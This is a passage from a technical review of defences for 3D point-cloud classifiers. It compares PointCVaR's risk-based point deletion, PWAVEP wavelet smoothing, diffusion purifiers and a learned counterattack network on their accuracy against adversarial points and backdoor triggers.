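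For a cloud of 1,024 points, the linear program has 2,049 variables, and the filter would have to solve a new program for every cloud. Li and colleagues instead rank the points by risk and delete the riskiest. They describe this as an estimate of the solution that is accurate enough in practice.

When risks are constant, the shortcut solves the whole-point problem exactly. Suppose a filter keeps a point with a risk of 0.40 and deletes one with a risk of 0.05. Swapping them replaces a higher risk with a lower one among the kept points, so the average of the tail can't rise. Repeating such swaps always leads to the set with the lowest risks. A similar swap works for fractional weights, so the linear program always has a best solution in which a higher-risk point never has more weight than a lower-risk one. Rounding that solution deletes the same points as the ranking, apart from ties.

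The argument also holds for the plain average of the risks, or for any other measure that cannot fall when one of the risks rises. CVaR therefore explains why Li and colleagues target the highest risks, but it doesn't affect which points the filter deletes, and the level $\alpha$ does not appear in the final algorithm. In practice, the filter's output depends on how it calculates the risks, how many points it deletes and whether it updates the risks as it deletes them.

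### One pass or twenty steps

The single-pass version, which the paper calls "vanilla", works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the noisy cloud, compute $S$ and calculate every point's risk $r_i$ from the gradients.
2. Multiply the number of points by the retention rate $\delta$, round up to get a rank $k$, and take the $k$-th lowest risk as the threshold.
3. Delete every point whose risk is equal to or above the threshold.
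4. Run the classifier on the remaining points and output its label.

The third step finds one threshold and compares every risk with it, which takes time proportional to the number of points and does not require a full sort.

With 1,024 points and a retention rate of 0.95, the threshold is the 973rd lowest risk, so the filter deletes 52 points. At the default retention rate for a single pass, 0.92, it deletes 82. Because the filter also deletes the point at the threshold, it may remove one more point than the retention rate implies. In the example with ten points and a retention rate of 0.8, it would delete three instead of two.

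Ties could in principle make the filter delete the whole cloud. This would happen if fewer than 52 points had any risk, because the threshold would then be zero. The geometric score helps prevent this, since almost every point affects the spacing a little.

PointCVaR deletes about the same share of points from every cloud, clean or noisy, whereas SOR deletes only the points that exceed its threshold. If an attacker adds 100 points to a cloud of 1,024, PointCVaR's default single pass removes 90, so at least ten of the attacker's points remain even if every deletion is correct. That may still restore the correct label if the attack needs most of its points, but a PointNet backdoor probably does not.

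The multi-step version runs the same procedure $I$ times, recalculating the risks from the reduced cloud and keeping a fraction $\delta^{1/I}$ of the points at each step. The defaults are $\delta=0.95$ and $I=20$, so each step keeps 99.74% of the points. This would delete 2.6 points per step at first, but the algorithm's rounding makes it three per step, or 60 in total. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, so the default takes twenty times as many passes as the single-step version.

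Li and colleagues delete points in steps because their method assumes that the risks stay constant during deletion, which is more likely when the filter deletes three points than when it deletes 82. They argue that the assumption holds if the scoring function is smooth and the retention rate is close to one. Max pooling fits this argument badly. When the point that supplies a maximum is deleted, the next-highest point replaces it, and that point's gradient for the feature jumps from zero to the deleted point's value. Even one deletion can therefore change some risks completely. Zheng and colleagues had already warned that scoring all points at once ignores how they depend on each other. They deleted the highest-scoring points five at a time and recalculated the scores after each batch.

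But Zheng and colleagues were trying to make the classifier fail. Repeatedly deleting the points with the largest gradients is an effective attack on a clean cloud, and the multi-step filter does something very similar. The filter limits the damage mainly by stopping after about 60 points, far fewer than the 200 that reduced PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%. It does not stop earlier if it has already removed all the outliers. Against a five-point trigger, at least 55 of the 60 deletions would remove genuine points from the object, and these would tend to be the most informative ones for the classifier.

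Repeated steps may be worth the extra computation because trigger points can hide one another. In the earlier toy example, the three trigger points have lamp features of 1.20, 1.19 and 1.18. Only the first supplies a maximum, so in the feature layer the other two have a risk of zero, like most of the chair, and a single pass ranks them among the safest points in the cloud. If the filter deletes the first point and recalculates the risks, the second has as large a gradient as the first had. After the second is deleted, the same happens with the third.

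In a real PointNet, the trigger points would be less completely hidden. The trigger may supply the maxima for hundreds of features, and small differences in position decide which of its points supplies each one, so several can have a high risk at once. The alignment step and the geometric score also give hidden points some risk. Still, any trigger point that supplies no maximum will rank well below the genuine critical points in the feature layers. At three deletions per step, removing a 31-point trigger takes at least 11 steps, and removing a 51-point trigger, the largest that *PointBA* allows, takes at least 17. Twenty steps delete 60 points, which leaves room for only nine mistakes when the trigger has 51.

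This explanation is an inference from how max pooling works. A simpler possibility is that genuine points outrank the trigger and use up the deletions, in which case deleting more points in a single pass should solve the problem. If the trigger points are hidden, a larger single pass should help much less than spreading the same number of deletions over more steps. The weakness should also be worst in PointNet, because in DGCNN and the transformers each point contributes to the features of others, so a trigger point can have a substantial gradient even if it supplies no maximum itself.

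A more direct check would be to count, before each step, how many of the remaining trigger points supply at least one maximum. Li and colleagues have released their code with clean and backdoored versions of both PointNet and DGCNN, so other researchers could run this check without training any models.

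## What risk-based deletion achieved in tests

Li and colleagues also measured accuracy after deletion, because the Wilcoxon tests could not show whether the riskiest points are the noisy ones. They trained PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and GDANet on clean data for the tests with random and adversarial points, and on poisoned data for the tests with a backdoor trigger. They filtered each noisy test set and ran the same network on the remaining points without retraining it. The single-pass filter kept 92% of the points, and the multi-step filter kept 95% over twenty steps.

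These are the results for PointNet on ModelNet40:

| Accuracy (%) after filtering | No filter | SOR | Single-pass | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global noise | 5.4 | 72.3 | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| Local noise | 52.6 | 65.7 | 63.9 | 70.0 |
| Added points, Hausdorff-limited | 0.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Added points, Chamfer-limited | 2.4 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 85.3 |
| Added objects | 0.4 | 36.9 | 48.9 | 62.8 |
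| Added clusters | 0.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Poison-label trigger | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 85.7 |
| Clean-label trigger | 39.2 | 37.3 | 39.6 | 78.3 |

### Random and adversarial points

Li and colleagues claim that multi-step removal consistently outperforms the older filters, and their tables support this. With PointNet, it beats random sampling, ROR, SOR and PointCleanNet in all 16 tests on the two datasets. With the other three networks, it beats ROR, SOR and PointCleanNet in all 18 tests.

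Against the Chamfer-limited attack on PointNet, multi-step removal beats SOR by only 0.4 percentage points on ModelNet40 (about ten objects) and 0.2 on ShapeNet (about six). The paper gives one figure per test and doesn't show how much it would vary if the network were retrained, so these two results are effectively ties. The advantage is much clearer for added objects on ModelNet40, where multi-step removal reaches 62.8% and PointCleanNet, the best of the older filters, reaches 48.2%.

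Single-pass removal is less consistent. SOR outperforms it on local noise on both datasets, and ROR slightly outperforms it on global noise with DGCNN and PCT on ShapeNet. But against the Chamfer-limited attack, a single pass works better than twenty steps on all four networks and both datasets. On ModelNet40, the difference is 4.0 percentage points for DGCNN, 3.4 for PointNet, 1.7 for GDANet and 1.2 for PCT.

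Li and colleagues explain that multi-step removal deletes too many genuine points when a cloud has few outliers, and their results on clean ModelNet40 clouds support this. Without noise, accuracy is 88.5% after a single pass and 85% after twenty steps, almost the same as the 88.7% and 85.3% under the Chamfer-limited attack. Both versions therefore seem to undo nearly all of the attack, and their accuracies differ because multi-step removal does more damage to any cloud. It does more damage even though it deletes fewer points, because at each step it removes the points that have become most important to the classifier.

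With global noise, multi-step removal reaches 88.0% accuracy, higher than on clean clouds. The number of points it deletes depends only on the size of the cloud, so when a cloud contains many high-risk outliers, it deletes them in place of points it would otherwise remove from the object.

Multi-step accuracy is lowest for added objects (62.8%), added clusters (67.8%) and local noise (70.0%). Added objects and clusters may contain more points than the filter deletes, while local noise lies so close to the surface that its risk may not stand out. Accuracy on ShapeNet is higher for all three (67.5%, 79.0% and 85.5%), but they are again the lowest results among the tests with random and adversarial points.

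### The poison-label trigger

The trigger in these tests was the small sphere at fixed coordinates that SOR failed to remove. For PointNet, single-pass PointCVaR did no better than SOR, raising accuracy from 4.1% to only 4.7% on ModelNet40 and leaving it at 10.0% on ShapeNet. Running PointCVaR in twenty steps raised accuracy to 85.7% on ModelNet40 and 88.9% on ShapeNet.

The other networks behave differently, as the published results of Li and colleagues show:

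| Accuracy (%) with the poison-label trigger | SOR | PointCleanNet | Single-pass | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 85.7 |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 14.6 | 4.1 | 83.7 | 88.6 |
| PCT, ModelNet40 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 83.6 | 87.7 |
| GDANet, ModelNet40 | 37.3 | 31.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| PointNet, ShapeNet | 10.0 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 88.9 |
| DGCNN, ShapeNet | 34.8 | 34.4 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
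| PCT, ShapeNet | 87.0 | 88.7 | 93.5 | 96.1 |
| GDANet, ShapeNet | 73.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 98.8 |

A single deletion pass fails only on PointNet. This is consistent with max pooling causing trigger points to mask one another, a problem that should be worst in PointNet.

The backdoors in those networks are also easier to disturb. In the paper's preprint, Li and colleagues report random sampling for all four networks. Random sampling uses no information about the classifier, yet with PCT on ModelNet40 it reaches 80.7%, 2.9 percentage points below single-pass PointCVaR and 7.0 below the multi-step version. The conference version omits the random-sampling results for PCT, DGCNN and GDANet, so someone who reads only that version would probably overestimate how much of the recovery on PCT depends on measuring risk.

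The evidence that risk matters is stronger for DGCNN, where random sampling reaches 61.4% and a single pass of PointCVaR reaches 83.7% after deleting only about 8% of the points. Deleting so few points at random would barely thin the trigger, so the filter must be removing points that the backdoor relies on.

### Twenty steps and the other settings

Li and colleagues also changed the settings one at a time, using ModelNet40:

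| Accuracy (%) after filtering | Global noise | Added points, Chamfer-limited | Poison-label trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, default settings | 82.4 | 88.7 | 4.7 |
| Single pass, no geometric score | 59.5 | 88.5 | 4.1 |
| Single pass, no multi-layer risks | 81.4 | 88.3 | 4.3 |
| Five steps | 88.0 | 86.9 | 35.8 |
| Twenty steps, default settings | 88.0 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Twenty steps, no geometric score | 87.2 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
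| Twenty steps, no multi-layer risks | 86.8 | 86.3 | 78.1 |

Five steps give 35.8% accuracy with the trigger. If the filter disabled the trigger on 38% of the objects outside the target class, and PointNet labelled 87% of those correctly, accuracy would be

$$4.1\% + 95.9\%\times0.38\times0.87\approx35.8\%.$$

So five steps probably leave a working trigger on more than half of the objects.

The total number of deletions can't explain the improvement, because the single pass deletes the most points and does the worst. At the default retention rates, the filter deletes 82 of 1,024 points in a single pass, 55 in five steps and 60 in twenty. This pattern fits the hiding explanation much better than the idea that genuine points simply outrank the trigger.

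Using more steps lowers accuracy under the Chamfer-limited attack, from 88.7% with one step to 86.9% with five and 85.3% with twenty. A single pass would therefore be better for a user who expects only a few stray adversarial points, but it would give almost no protection if the PointNet contained a backdoor.

The geometric score matters most for global noise when points are deleted in a single pass. Without it, accuracy falls from 82.4% to 59.5%, whereas with twenty steps the loss is only 0.8 percentage points. This may again be because some points are hidden. The geometric score can reveal random outliers that supply no maximum, but repeated deletion exposes them even without the score.

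Li and colleagues conclude that only the number of steps substantially affects the multi-step version, which slightly understates the value of combining several layers. Without multi-layer risks, accuracy with the trigger falls by 7.6 percentage points, to 78.1%, although the result for the Chamfer-limited attack improves slightly.

They also replaced the classification score with either the largest of the classifier's raw class scores or the sum of those scores. In a single pass, this lowered accuracy under global noise to 76.7% with the largest score and 77.2% with the sum. It changed accuracy under the Chamfer-limited attack by at most 0.4 percentage points. The filter does not depend on one exact definition of the score, which is useful because the predicted label is wrong in most of these clouds.

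### The claim of more than 80% accuracy

Li and colleagues say multi-step PointCVaR is the only method that effectively removes backdoor triggers, with accuracy above 80% across all models and datasets. This is correct for the poison-label attack, where the method's lowest accuracy is 85.7%, on PointNet. Other filters also exceed 80% on some networks, and PointCleanNet reaches 93.6% with GDANet on ShapeNet, but none of them works on PointNet.

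Against the clean-label attack, multi-step removal reaches 78.3% on ModelNet40 and 75.4% on ShapeNet. The paper reports this attack only for PointNet, so it has no clean-label result above 80%, and the claim is wrong for this attack.

Despite the shortfall, the accuracy of 78.3% suggests that the filter disables most of the clean-label triggers. In the original tests of this attack, a PointNet with the backdoor scored 84.6% on clean ModelNet40 clouds. If filtering lowers accuracy by about five percentage points, as it does on clean clouds, the most one could expect is around 80%, which is close to 78.3%. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained their networks differently.

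### Clean clouds and running time

On clean ModelNet40 clouds, accuracy is 88.5% after a single pass and 85% after twenty steps. Li and colleagues show the unfiltered accuracy only in a plot, at around 90%, so the single pass lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points and the twenty steps by about five. In other researchers' tests with PointNet, SOR lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points, so the multi-step version is probably more harmful than SOR for a classifier that mostly receives clean clouds.

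Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often noise occurs. Under global noise, multi-step removal raises PointNet's accuracy by 82.6 percentage points. If a share $p$ of the clouds has this noise and the rest are clean, the filter improves overall accuracy when

$$82.6\,p>5\,(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be more than about 6%. For the single pass, with a gain of 77.0 points and a loss of 1.5, it is about 2%. This treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone who fears a deliberate attack more than an ordinary error might accept the loss even if attacks are far rarer than that.

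Deleting more points lowers clean accuracy further, especially in the multi-step version. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of salient points, the ones the classifier needs to recognise the object. They found that accuracy on noisy clouds rises faster than accuracy on clean clouds falls, and concluded that a suitable retention rate always exists. An experimenter who knows what noise is present can easily find that rate by comparing results, but a user who doesn't know how many outliers to expect has to guess. The same two default rates also gave good results on ShapeNet, though those tests used the same kinds of noise.

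Li and colleagues report that single-pass removal is about as fast as SOR and more than ten times as fast as PointCleanNet, even excluding PointCleanNet's training time. Twenty steps should take roughly twenty times as long as one, so multi-step removal would be slower than PointCleanNet if PointCleanNet takes only a little more than ten times as long as a single pass. The speed claim therefore applies to single-pass removal, which does not stop triggers in PointNet.

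### PointCVaR in front of other defences

Li and colleagues also combined single-pass PointCVaR with three existing defences for PointNet. In DUP-Net, it replaced SOR as the stage before the upsampler. PointCutMix trains a network on clouds assembled from parts of two objects, and adversarial training (PGD in the table) trains it on clouds that an attack has altered. With these two defences, PointCVaR filtered the test clouds before the trained network classified them.

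The attacks included some that move points, among them SI-ADV and the kNN attack, which penalises large gaps between neighbouring points. These are the results on ModelNet40:

| Accuracy (%) | DUP-Net with SOR | DUP-Net with PointCVaR | PointCutMix | PointCutMix with PointCVaR | PGD | PGD with PointCVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added points, Chamfer-limited | 85.3 | 87.3 | 2.8 | 89.8 | 3.8 | 88.9 |
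| Added clusters | 63.7 | 64.5 | 4.3 | 87.2 | 6.6 | 80.3 |
| Moved points, 2018 attack | 85.9 | 86.2 | 1.8 | 89.1 | 1.9 | 87.7 |
| Moved points, kNN | 77.1 | 81.8 | 39.2 | 75.6 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
| Moved points, SI-ADV | 40.1 | 81.7 | 2.3 | 80.3 | 4.2 | 78.3 |
| Dropped points | 61.1 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |

Adding PointCVaR to PointCutMix or adversarial training greatly improves accuracy compared with using no filter. Averaged over the six attacks, it raises the accuracy of adversarial training from 23.7% to 83.0% on ModelNet40 and from 37.2% to 93.2% on ShapeNet. SOR might have produced much of this improvement too, since even random deletion undoes much of the Chamfer-limited attack, but the paper doesn't test SOR with these two defences.

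DUP-Net gives a fairer comparison because it already includes SOR. In that comparison, PointCVaR adds between 0.3 and 4.7 percentage points for five of the six attacks on ModelNet40, and at most 0.4 on ShapeNet. The exception is SI-ADV, where accuracy rises from 40.1% to 81.7% on ModelNet40 and from 45.9% to 92.5% on ShapeNet. SI-ADV slides points along the surface, where they may still be evenly spaced, so SOR is unlikely to delete them even though they can have a large influence on the output. This is the best evidence that measuring influence finds harmful points that geometric filtering misses, even when the attack adds no points.

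Against dropped points, PointCVaR makes almost no difference on ModelNet40, as expected of a filter that only deletes.

The PointCutMix row of the ShapeNet results may contain a mistake. Without PointCVaR, PointCutMix has exactly the same accuracy on ShapeNet as on ModelNet40 for three of the six attacks (2.8%, 39.2% and 1.8%). The two test sets have different objects and classes, so this would be a strange coincidence, and the ShapeNet gains for PointCutMix may be unreliable.

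### Attackers who know about the filter

None of the experiments in the published paper used an attacker who knew about PointCVaR. The code that Li and colleagues released is consistent with this. Its script applies different filters to ready-made sets of noisy test clouds for PointNet and DGCNN, so the positions of the adversarial points do not depend on which filter is used.

The paper describes PointCutMix and adversarial training as vulnerable to adaptive attacks, apparently meaning attacks computed on the networks trained with these methods. That would explain accuracies as low as 1.8%. Such attacks are adapted to the training method but not to the filter added later.

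An adaptive attack reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to zero. PointCVaR shares some of SOR's weaknesses, since an attacker with the classifier's parameters can calculate the same risks as the defender. An adaptive attack might still fail against PointCVaR, but the high accuracies in this section apply only to attackers who did not plan for the filter. This includes the backdoor results, where the attacker chose the trigger without considering PointCVaR.

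### A disagreement about triggers

Lan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CloudFort*, claim that PointCVaR has limited effect on backdoor triggers and focuses mainly on random and adversarial noise. They give this as a reason for their own defence, which compares the classifier's predictions for many partial copies of a cloud. The only source they cite for this claim is the PointCVaR paper. They tested CloudFort and a simplified version of it, but not PointCVaR.

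The claim is accurate for single-pass removal on PointNet, which left the trigger working almost every time. But it contradicts the source that Lan and colleagues cite if applied to the multi-step version, which had an accuracy of at least 85.7% on every network with the poison-label trigger. Their figures for CloudFort don't allow an indirect comparison either, because they count triggered objects from one chosen source class at a time, while Li and colleagues report accuracy over the whole test set.

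The claim could still be right about other triggers. Li and colleagues tested only the small sphere at fixed coordinates, while Lan and colleagues used PCBA's cluster of 32 points. There is some reason to expect multi-step removal to work on PCBA too. It deletes 60 points, which is enough to remove the whole cluster, and matching the object's density does not hide a cluster's influence on the output. In all 36 PCBA clouds examined earlier, some of the trigger points were also critical points, so at least those should have a high risk. But the filter would have to find nearly all 32 before it used up its deletions on the object, and neither group tested whether it does.

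## Repairing points that were moved, not added

PointCVaR only deletes points, which suits attacks that add them. If an attacker adds 50 points to a cloud of 1,024 and the filter deletes exactly those 50, the classifier receives the original cloud. Deletion can't restore the original cloud when an attack slightly shifts all 1,024 points, because deleting a shifted point removes part of the object and leaves the remaining points in the wrong places.

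Alonso and colleagues explain that many tiny shifts can have a large effect because the network has many inputs, and small changes to them can add up in its features. A cloud of 1,024 points, for example, has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose a wrong class's score has a gradient of 0.1 for every coordinate, and the attacker moves each coordinate by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by about 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 3.1. Deleting 8% of the points reduces the increase only to about 2.8.

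Real gradients are much less even, so deleting the most influential points removes more of the effect than it would if the gradients were even. This is probably why PointCVaR still helped against SI-ADV, which slides points along the surface. The alternative is purification, which keeps most of the shifted points and tries to move them back.

### Frequencies on a graph of neighbours

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, combine a little deletion with some smoothing. They are a different group from the makers of PointCVaR. Their method links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, which turns the cloud into a graph, and treats the x, y and z coordinates as three signals on that graph. A signal $h$ gives each point one number, and its roughness is the sum of squared differences across all links:

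$$h^{\top}Lh=\sum_{(i,j)}(h_i-h_j)^2$$

The graph Laplacian $L$ is a matrix with each point's number of links on its diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. Its eigenvectors are the graph's basic patterns, and each pattern's eigenvalue is its frequency. The more a pattern changes between neighbouring points, the higher its frequency.

For example, suppose eight points form a ring, each linked to the two beside it, and an attacker moves every point up or down by 0.1. The squared shifts always sum to 0.08, and dividing the roughness by this sum gives the average frequency.

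| Pattern of shifts | Roughness | Average frequency | Earth to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight up | 0 | 0 | – |
| Four up, then four down | 0.08 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Alternately up and down | 0.32 | 4 | 0.4 |

The last column illustrates the argument that subtle attacks use high frequencies. It gives a form of the earth mover's distance (EMD), which treats upward shifts as piles of earth and downward shifts as holes, and adds up how far the earth must travel along the links to fill the holes. In the alternating pattern every pile has a hole next to it, so the distance is half as large, although the individual shifts are the same size.

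Li, Liu and colleagues derive a general version. If $\hat\Delta_k$ is the part of the perturbation with frequency $\lambda_k$, and the graph has $N$ points and $|\mathcal E|$ links, then

$$\mathrm{EMD}\le\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal E|}}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{\hat\Delta_k^2}{\lambda_k}}.$$

High frequencies make one bound smaller, but the bound on the Chamfer distance depends only on the total size of the perturbation. An attacker who limits only that distance therefore has no reason to prefer high frequencies.

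To check the argument, they added perturbations of equal total size to each of ten frequency bands. The Chamfer distance stayed nearly constant, while the EMD fell as the frequency rose. The perturbations were large, moving each point by about 0.06 on average, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring points in a cloud of 1,024. For much smaller shifts, the ordinary EMD hardly depends on the pattern, because each point's best match is its own original. The experiment used artificial perturbations, so it doesn't show which frequencies real attacks use. Better evidence comes from how well smoothing works against those attacks.

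### How PWAVEP scores, smooths and deletes

The simplest way to smooth a cloud is to apply a low-pass filter, which removes every pattern above a chosen frequency. But each basic pattern can extend over the whole object, so removing one to repair a chair's seat may also distort its legs. PWAVEP therefore uses wavelets, which measure how much a signal varies around one point at one scale. Each point gets a coefficient for every scale, and a separate set of coefficients describes the smooth overall shape. An inverse transform turns all these coefficients back into coordinates.

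The method has five steps:

1. Build the graph and compute the wavelet coefficients.
2. Run the classifier on the suspect cloud and calculate how strongly its loss depends on each fine-scale coefficient.
3. Combine these gradients with a measure of local sparsity to give every point a risk score, and rank the points.
4. For each point between the top 1% and the top 10%, find the fine scale with the largest gradient and set the point's coefficient at that scale to zero. Then rebuild the cloud.
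5. Delete the top 1%.

In a cloud of 1,024 points, the method deletes 10 points and smooths 92. The smoothing can also move their neighbours slightly, because the wavelets of nearby points overlap. The score for point $i$ is

$$S_i=\sum_{s=S/2}^{S}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\psi_{s,i}}\right\rVert_2+\beta\,(d_i-\bar d)^2,$$

where $\psi_{s,i}$ is the point's coefficient at scale $s$, $d_i$ is its average distance to its graph neighbours, $\bar d$ is the mean of those distances and $\beta=1$.

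Like PointCVaR's risk score, PWAVEP's score uses gradients, the predicted label and the spacing between points. The main difference is that PWAVEP filters the coordinate gradients by scale. A point scores highly when its gradient differs sharply from those of its neighbours, while a gradient shared by a whole region contributes little. The loss $\mathcal L$ also contains a small term for the size of the features in one layer of the network.

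Li, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when they set the selected coefficients to zero and fell as they kept more of them. Deleting much more than 1% of the points lowered accuracy and moved the cloud further from the original shape.

### PointCVaR tested again

The PWAVEP tests give an independent check on PointCVaR. They cover four networks, two datasets and five attacks, all of which move existing points. The attacks include GeoA3, SI-ADV and HiT-ADV, which hides larger deformations in strongly curved parts of the object. Of the 40 comparisons, PointCVaR beat SOR in 39, and PWAVEP beat PointCVaR in 37.

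Li, Liu and colleagues built the low-pass filter below as a baseline. It removes all frequencies above 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 2. Ada3Diff is a diffusion method described later in this section.

| Accuracy (%) on ModelNet40 | SOR | PointCVaR | Low-pass | Ada3Diff | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-ADV, PointNet | 63.11 | 65.90 | 68.35 | 51.10 | 75.50 |
| SI-ADV, PointNet++ | 71.09 | 78.04 | 78.43 | 55.62 | 83.68 |
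| SI-ADV, DGCNN | 61.79 | 66.82 | 75.68 | 75.74 | 74.45 |
| SI-ADV, CurveNet | 67.70 | 73.48 | 78.66 | 73.53 | 85.42 |
| GeoA3, DGCNN | 58.73 | 68.55 | 77.20 | 78.86 | 74.45 |
| HiT-ADV, PointNet | 59.61 | 65.60 | 60.07 | 63.24 | 66.49 |
| HiT-ADV, DGCNN | 64.63 | 76.24 | 63.17 | 65.07 | 77.02 |

Against SI-ADV, the low-pass filter beats PointCVaR on all four networks without using the classifier. On DGCNN it also slightly beats PWAVEP, so much of the benefit there seems to come from smoothing rather than from choosing the right points. The comparison may overstate how well the low-pass filter works, because its makers searched for the best cutoff.

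Against the HiT-ADV attack on DGCNN, the low-pass filter instead does worse than SOR, and PWAVEP is less than one percentage point ahead of PointCVaR. HiT-ADV deforms regions with smooth, bell-shaped functions, so its changes probably have lower frequencies than those the filter removes. An attack can therefore be hard to notice even if it doesn't rely on high frequencies.

Neither kind of smoothing restores the original cloud very closely. Under SI-ADV on DGCNN and ModelNet40, the attacked clouds had a Chamfer distance of 0.00152 from the originals. PWAVEP reduced it only to 0.00143 and PointCVaR to 0.00147, while the low-pass filter increased it to 0.00271. All three methods still raised accuracy from 0.18% to between 66.82% and 75.68%, so disturbing the attacker's exact arrangement seems to matter more than returning points to their original positions.

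A further test used the Chamfer-limited attack that adds points, where deletion should do well:

| Accuracy (%) with added points | PointNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet, ShapeNet | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ShapeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.31 | 3.62 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| PointCVaR | 88.57 | 97.70 | 84.24 | 95.48 |
| PWAVEP | 91.06 | 98.47 | 87.25 | 96.24 |

PWAVEP does better here although it deletes only about ten points. The paper doesn't specify which version of PointCVaR it tested, but it was probably the single-pass version. PointCVaR's result of 88.57% for PointNet on ModelNet40 is close to the original 88.7% for a single pass and well above the 85.3% for twenty steps.

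PWAVEP lowers accuracy on clean clouds by about one percentage point. It needs no training, but it needs the classifier's gradients. When Li, Liu and colleagues instead estimated the gradients from the classifier's outputs, accuracy under attack fell by 5.24 points on average and by as much as 18.99 points on PointNet++. They assume that the defender has no clean data, yet recommend using a small validation set to choose the layer whose features enter the loss. No single layer worked best in all their tests.

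Neither the main paper nor its appendices test a backdoor or an attacker who knows about PWAVEP. The attackers know the classifier but compute their clouds without accounting for a defence. PWAVEP might not remove PointBA's sphere, because it would delete at most ten of the sphere's points and PointNet may need only one or two to activate the backdoor. Smoothing might not help either. If the sphere has 31 points and is well separated from the object, the 20 nearest neighbours of each trigger point all belong to the trigger, so the sphere is disconnected from the rest of the graph. Removing high frequencies would then smooth the sphere but leave its centre in place.

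### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion methods learn what clean clouds look like and move a suspect cloud towards that distribution. They first add random noise to every point:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the suspect cloud, $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ increases. A network trained on clean clouds then removes the noise step by step. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the size of an adversarial shift of 0.05. The noise masks the shift, and the network rebuilds a plausible surface. More noise masks larger shifts but also destroys more real detail.

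*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) uses ten of a possible 200 noise steps. A second network, the encoder, summarises the suspect cloud to guide the denoising. Averaged over six networks, PointDP lowered clean accuracy on ModelNet40 by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy under attack averaged 75.9%, 12.6 points higher than with IF-Defense.

Sun had also led the work that reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to zero, and in this paper the team tested PointDP against attacks that take the purifier into account. One targeted the encoder's summary. Another, which the team considers the strongest, approximated gradients through the whole denoising process and left accuracy between 70.7% and 79.2% across the six networks. These tests used only 128 clouds, so each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP still relies on gradient obfuscation. They argue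 that randomness at every step makes this obfuscation much harder to overcome than SOR's missing gradient, but they don't rule out a stronger attack.

*Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the amount of noise it adds to a point cloud according to the cloud's estimated distortion. For each point, it fits a plane to a neighbourhood of ten points and measures how far the point lies from that plane. A higher average distance suggests greater distortion, so the method uses more noise steps, up to 20. It repeats the whole process four times. It has no encoder for an attacker to target.

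Their tests on CurveNet include AdvPC and AOF, two attacks that make large changes so that they transfer better between networks:

| Accuracy (%) of CurveNet on ModelNet40 | Clean | AdvPC | AOF | 200 dropped | Attack aware of the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOR | 91.0 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 78.8 | 15.5 |
| IF-Defense | 86.7 | 62.3 | 47.3 | 77.6 | 32.0 |
| Fixed diffusion, 20 steps | 86.4 | 85.4 | 83.6 | 75.4 | – |
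| Ada3Diff | 88.4 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 78.1 | 72.8 |

Diffusion helps most when the changes are large. Most of the gain comes from diffusion itself, since adjusting the noise adds at most 2.7 points over the fixed version. The last column supports the earlier suspicion that IF-Defense had not been tested against a thorough enough adaptive attack. The paper's caption suggests that Zhang and colleagues designed the attack in that column for Ada3Diff. If so, attacks tailored to SOR and IF-Defense could lower their accuracy further.

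Ada3Diff may underestimate the damage when points slide along a flat surface, because they stay on their fitted plane. It may then add too little noise. Zhang and colleagues did not include SI-ADV in these tests. In the PWAVEP tests, Ada3Diff scored 51.10% against it on PointNet, well below SOR. That result comes from a reimplementation, because no official code was available.

PointDP also did much worse when another group tested it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, found that it averaged 46.9% against five attacks on DGCNN, compared with 31.4% for SOR. PointDP reached only 13.5% against SI-ADV. But they used five noise steps instead of ten and clouds of 2,048 points, so this was not an exact replication.

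### Learning the opposite shift

Adversarial Point Counterattack (APC; Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on attacked clouds paired with their clean originals. For each point, the network uses the point's neighbours and a summary of the whole object to compute a correction, which APC adds to the point's coordinates. The similarly named AdvPC is an older attack.

Training adjusts the purifier but not the classifier. The loss rewards corrections that bring the points near the original surface, bring the classifier's features close to those of the clean cloud and lead to the correct label. Matching the features improved accuracy more than matching the surface did.

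APC networks trained on a single attack averaged 86.2% on that attack but only 74.8% on others. Jung and colleagues therefore trained on three attacks: one that shifts points while keeping neighbours close together, one that drops points, and HiT-ADV. They also run SOR before the purifier.

| Average accuracy (%) over 11 attacks, ModelNet40 | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOR | 65.8 | 75.1 | 69.6 |
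| IF-Defense | 80.6 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| APC trained with the same classifier | 84.7 | 84.9 | 83.4 |
| APC trained with PointNet | 84.7 | 83.1 | 81.5 |
| APC trained with DGCNN | 77.2 | 83.0 | 83.4 |

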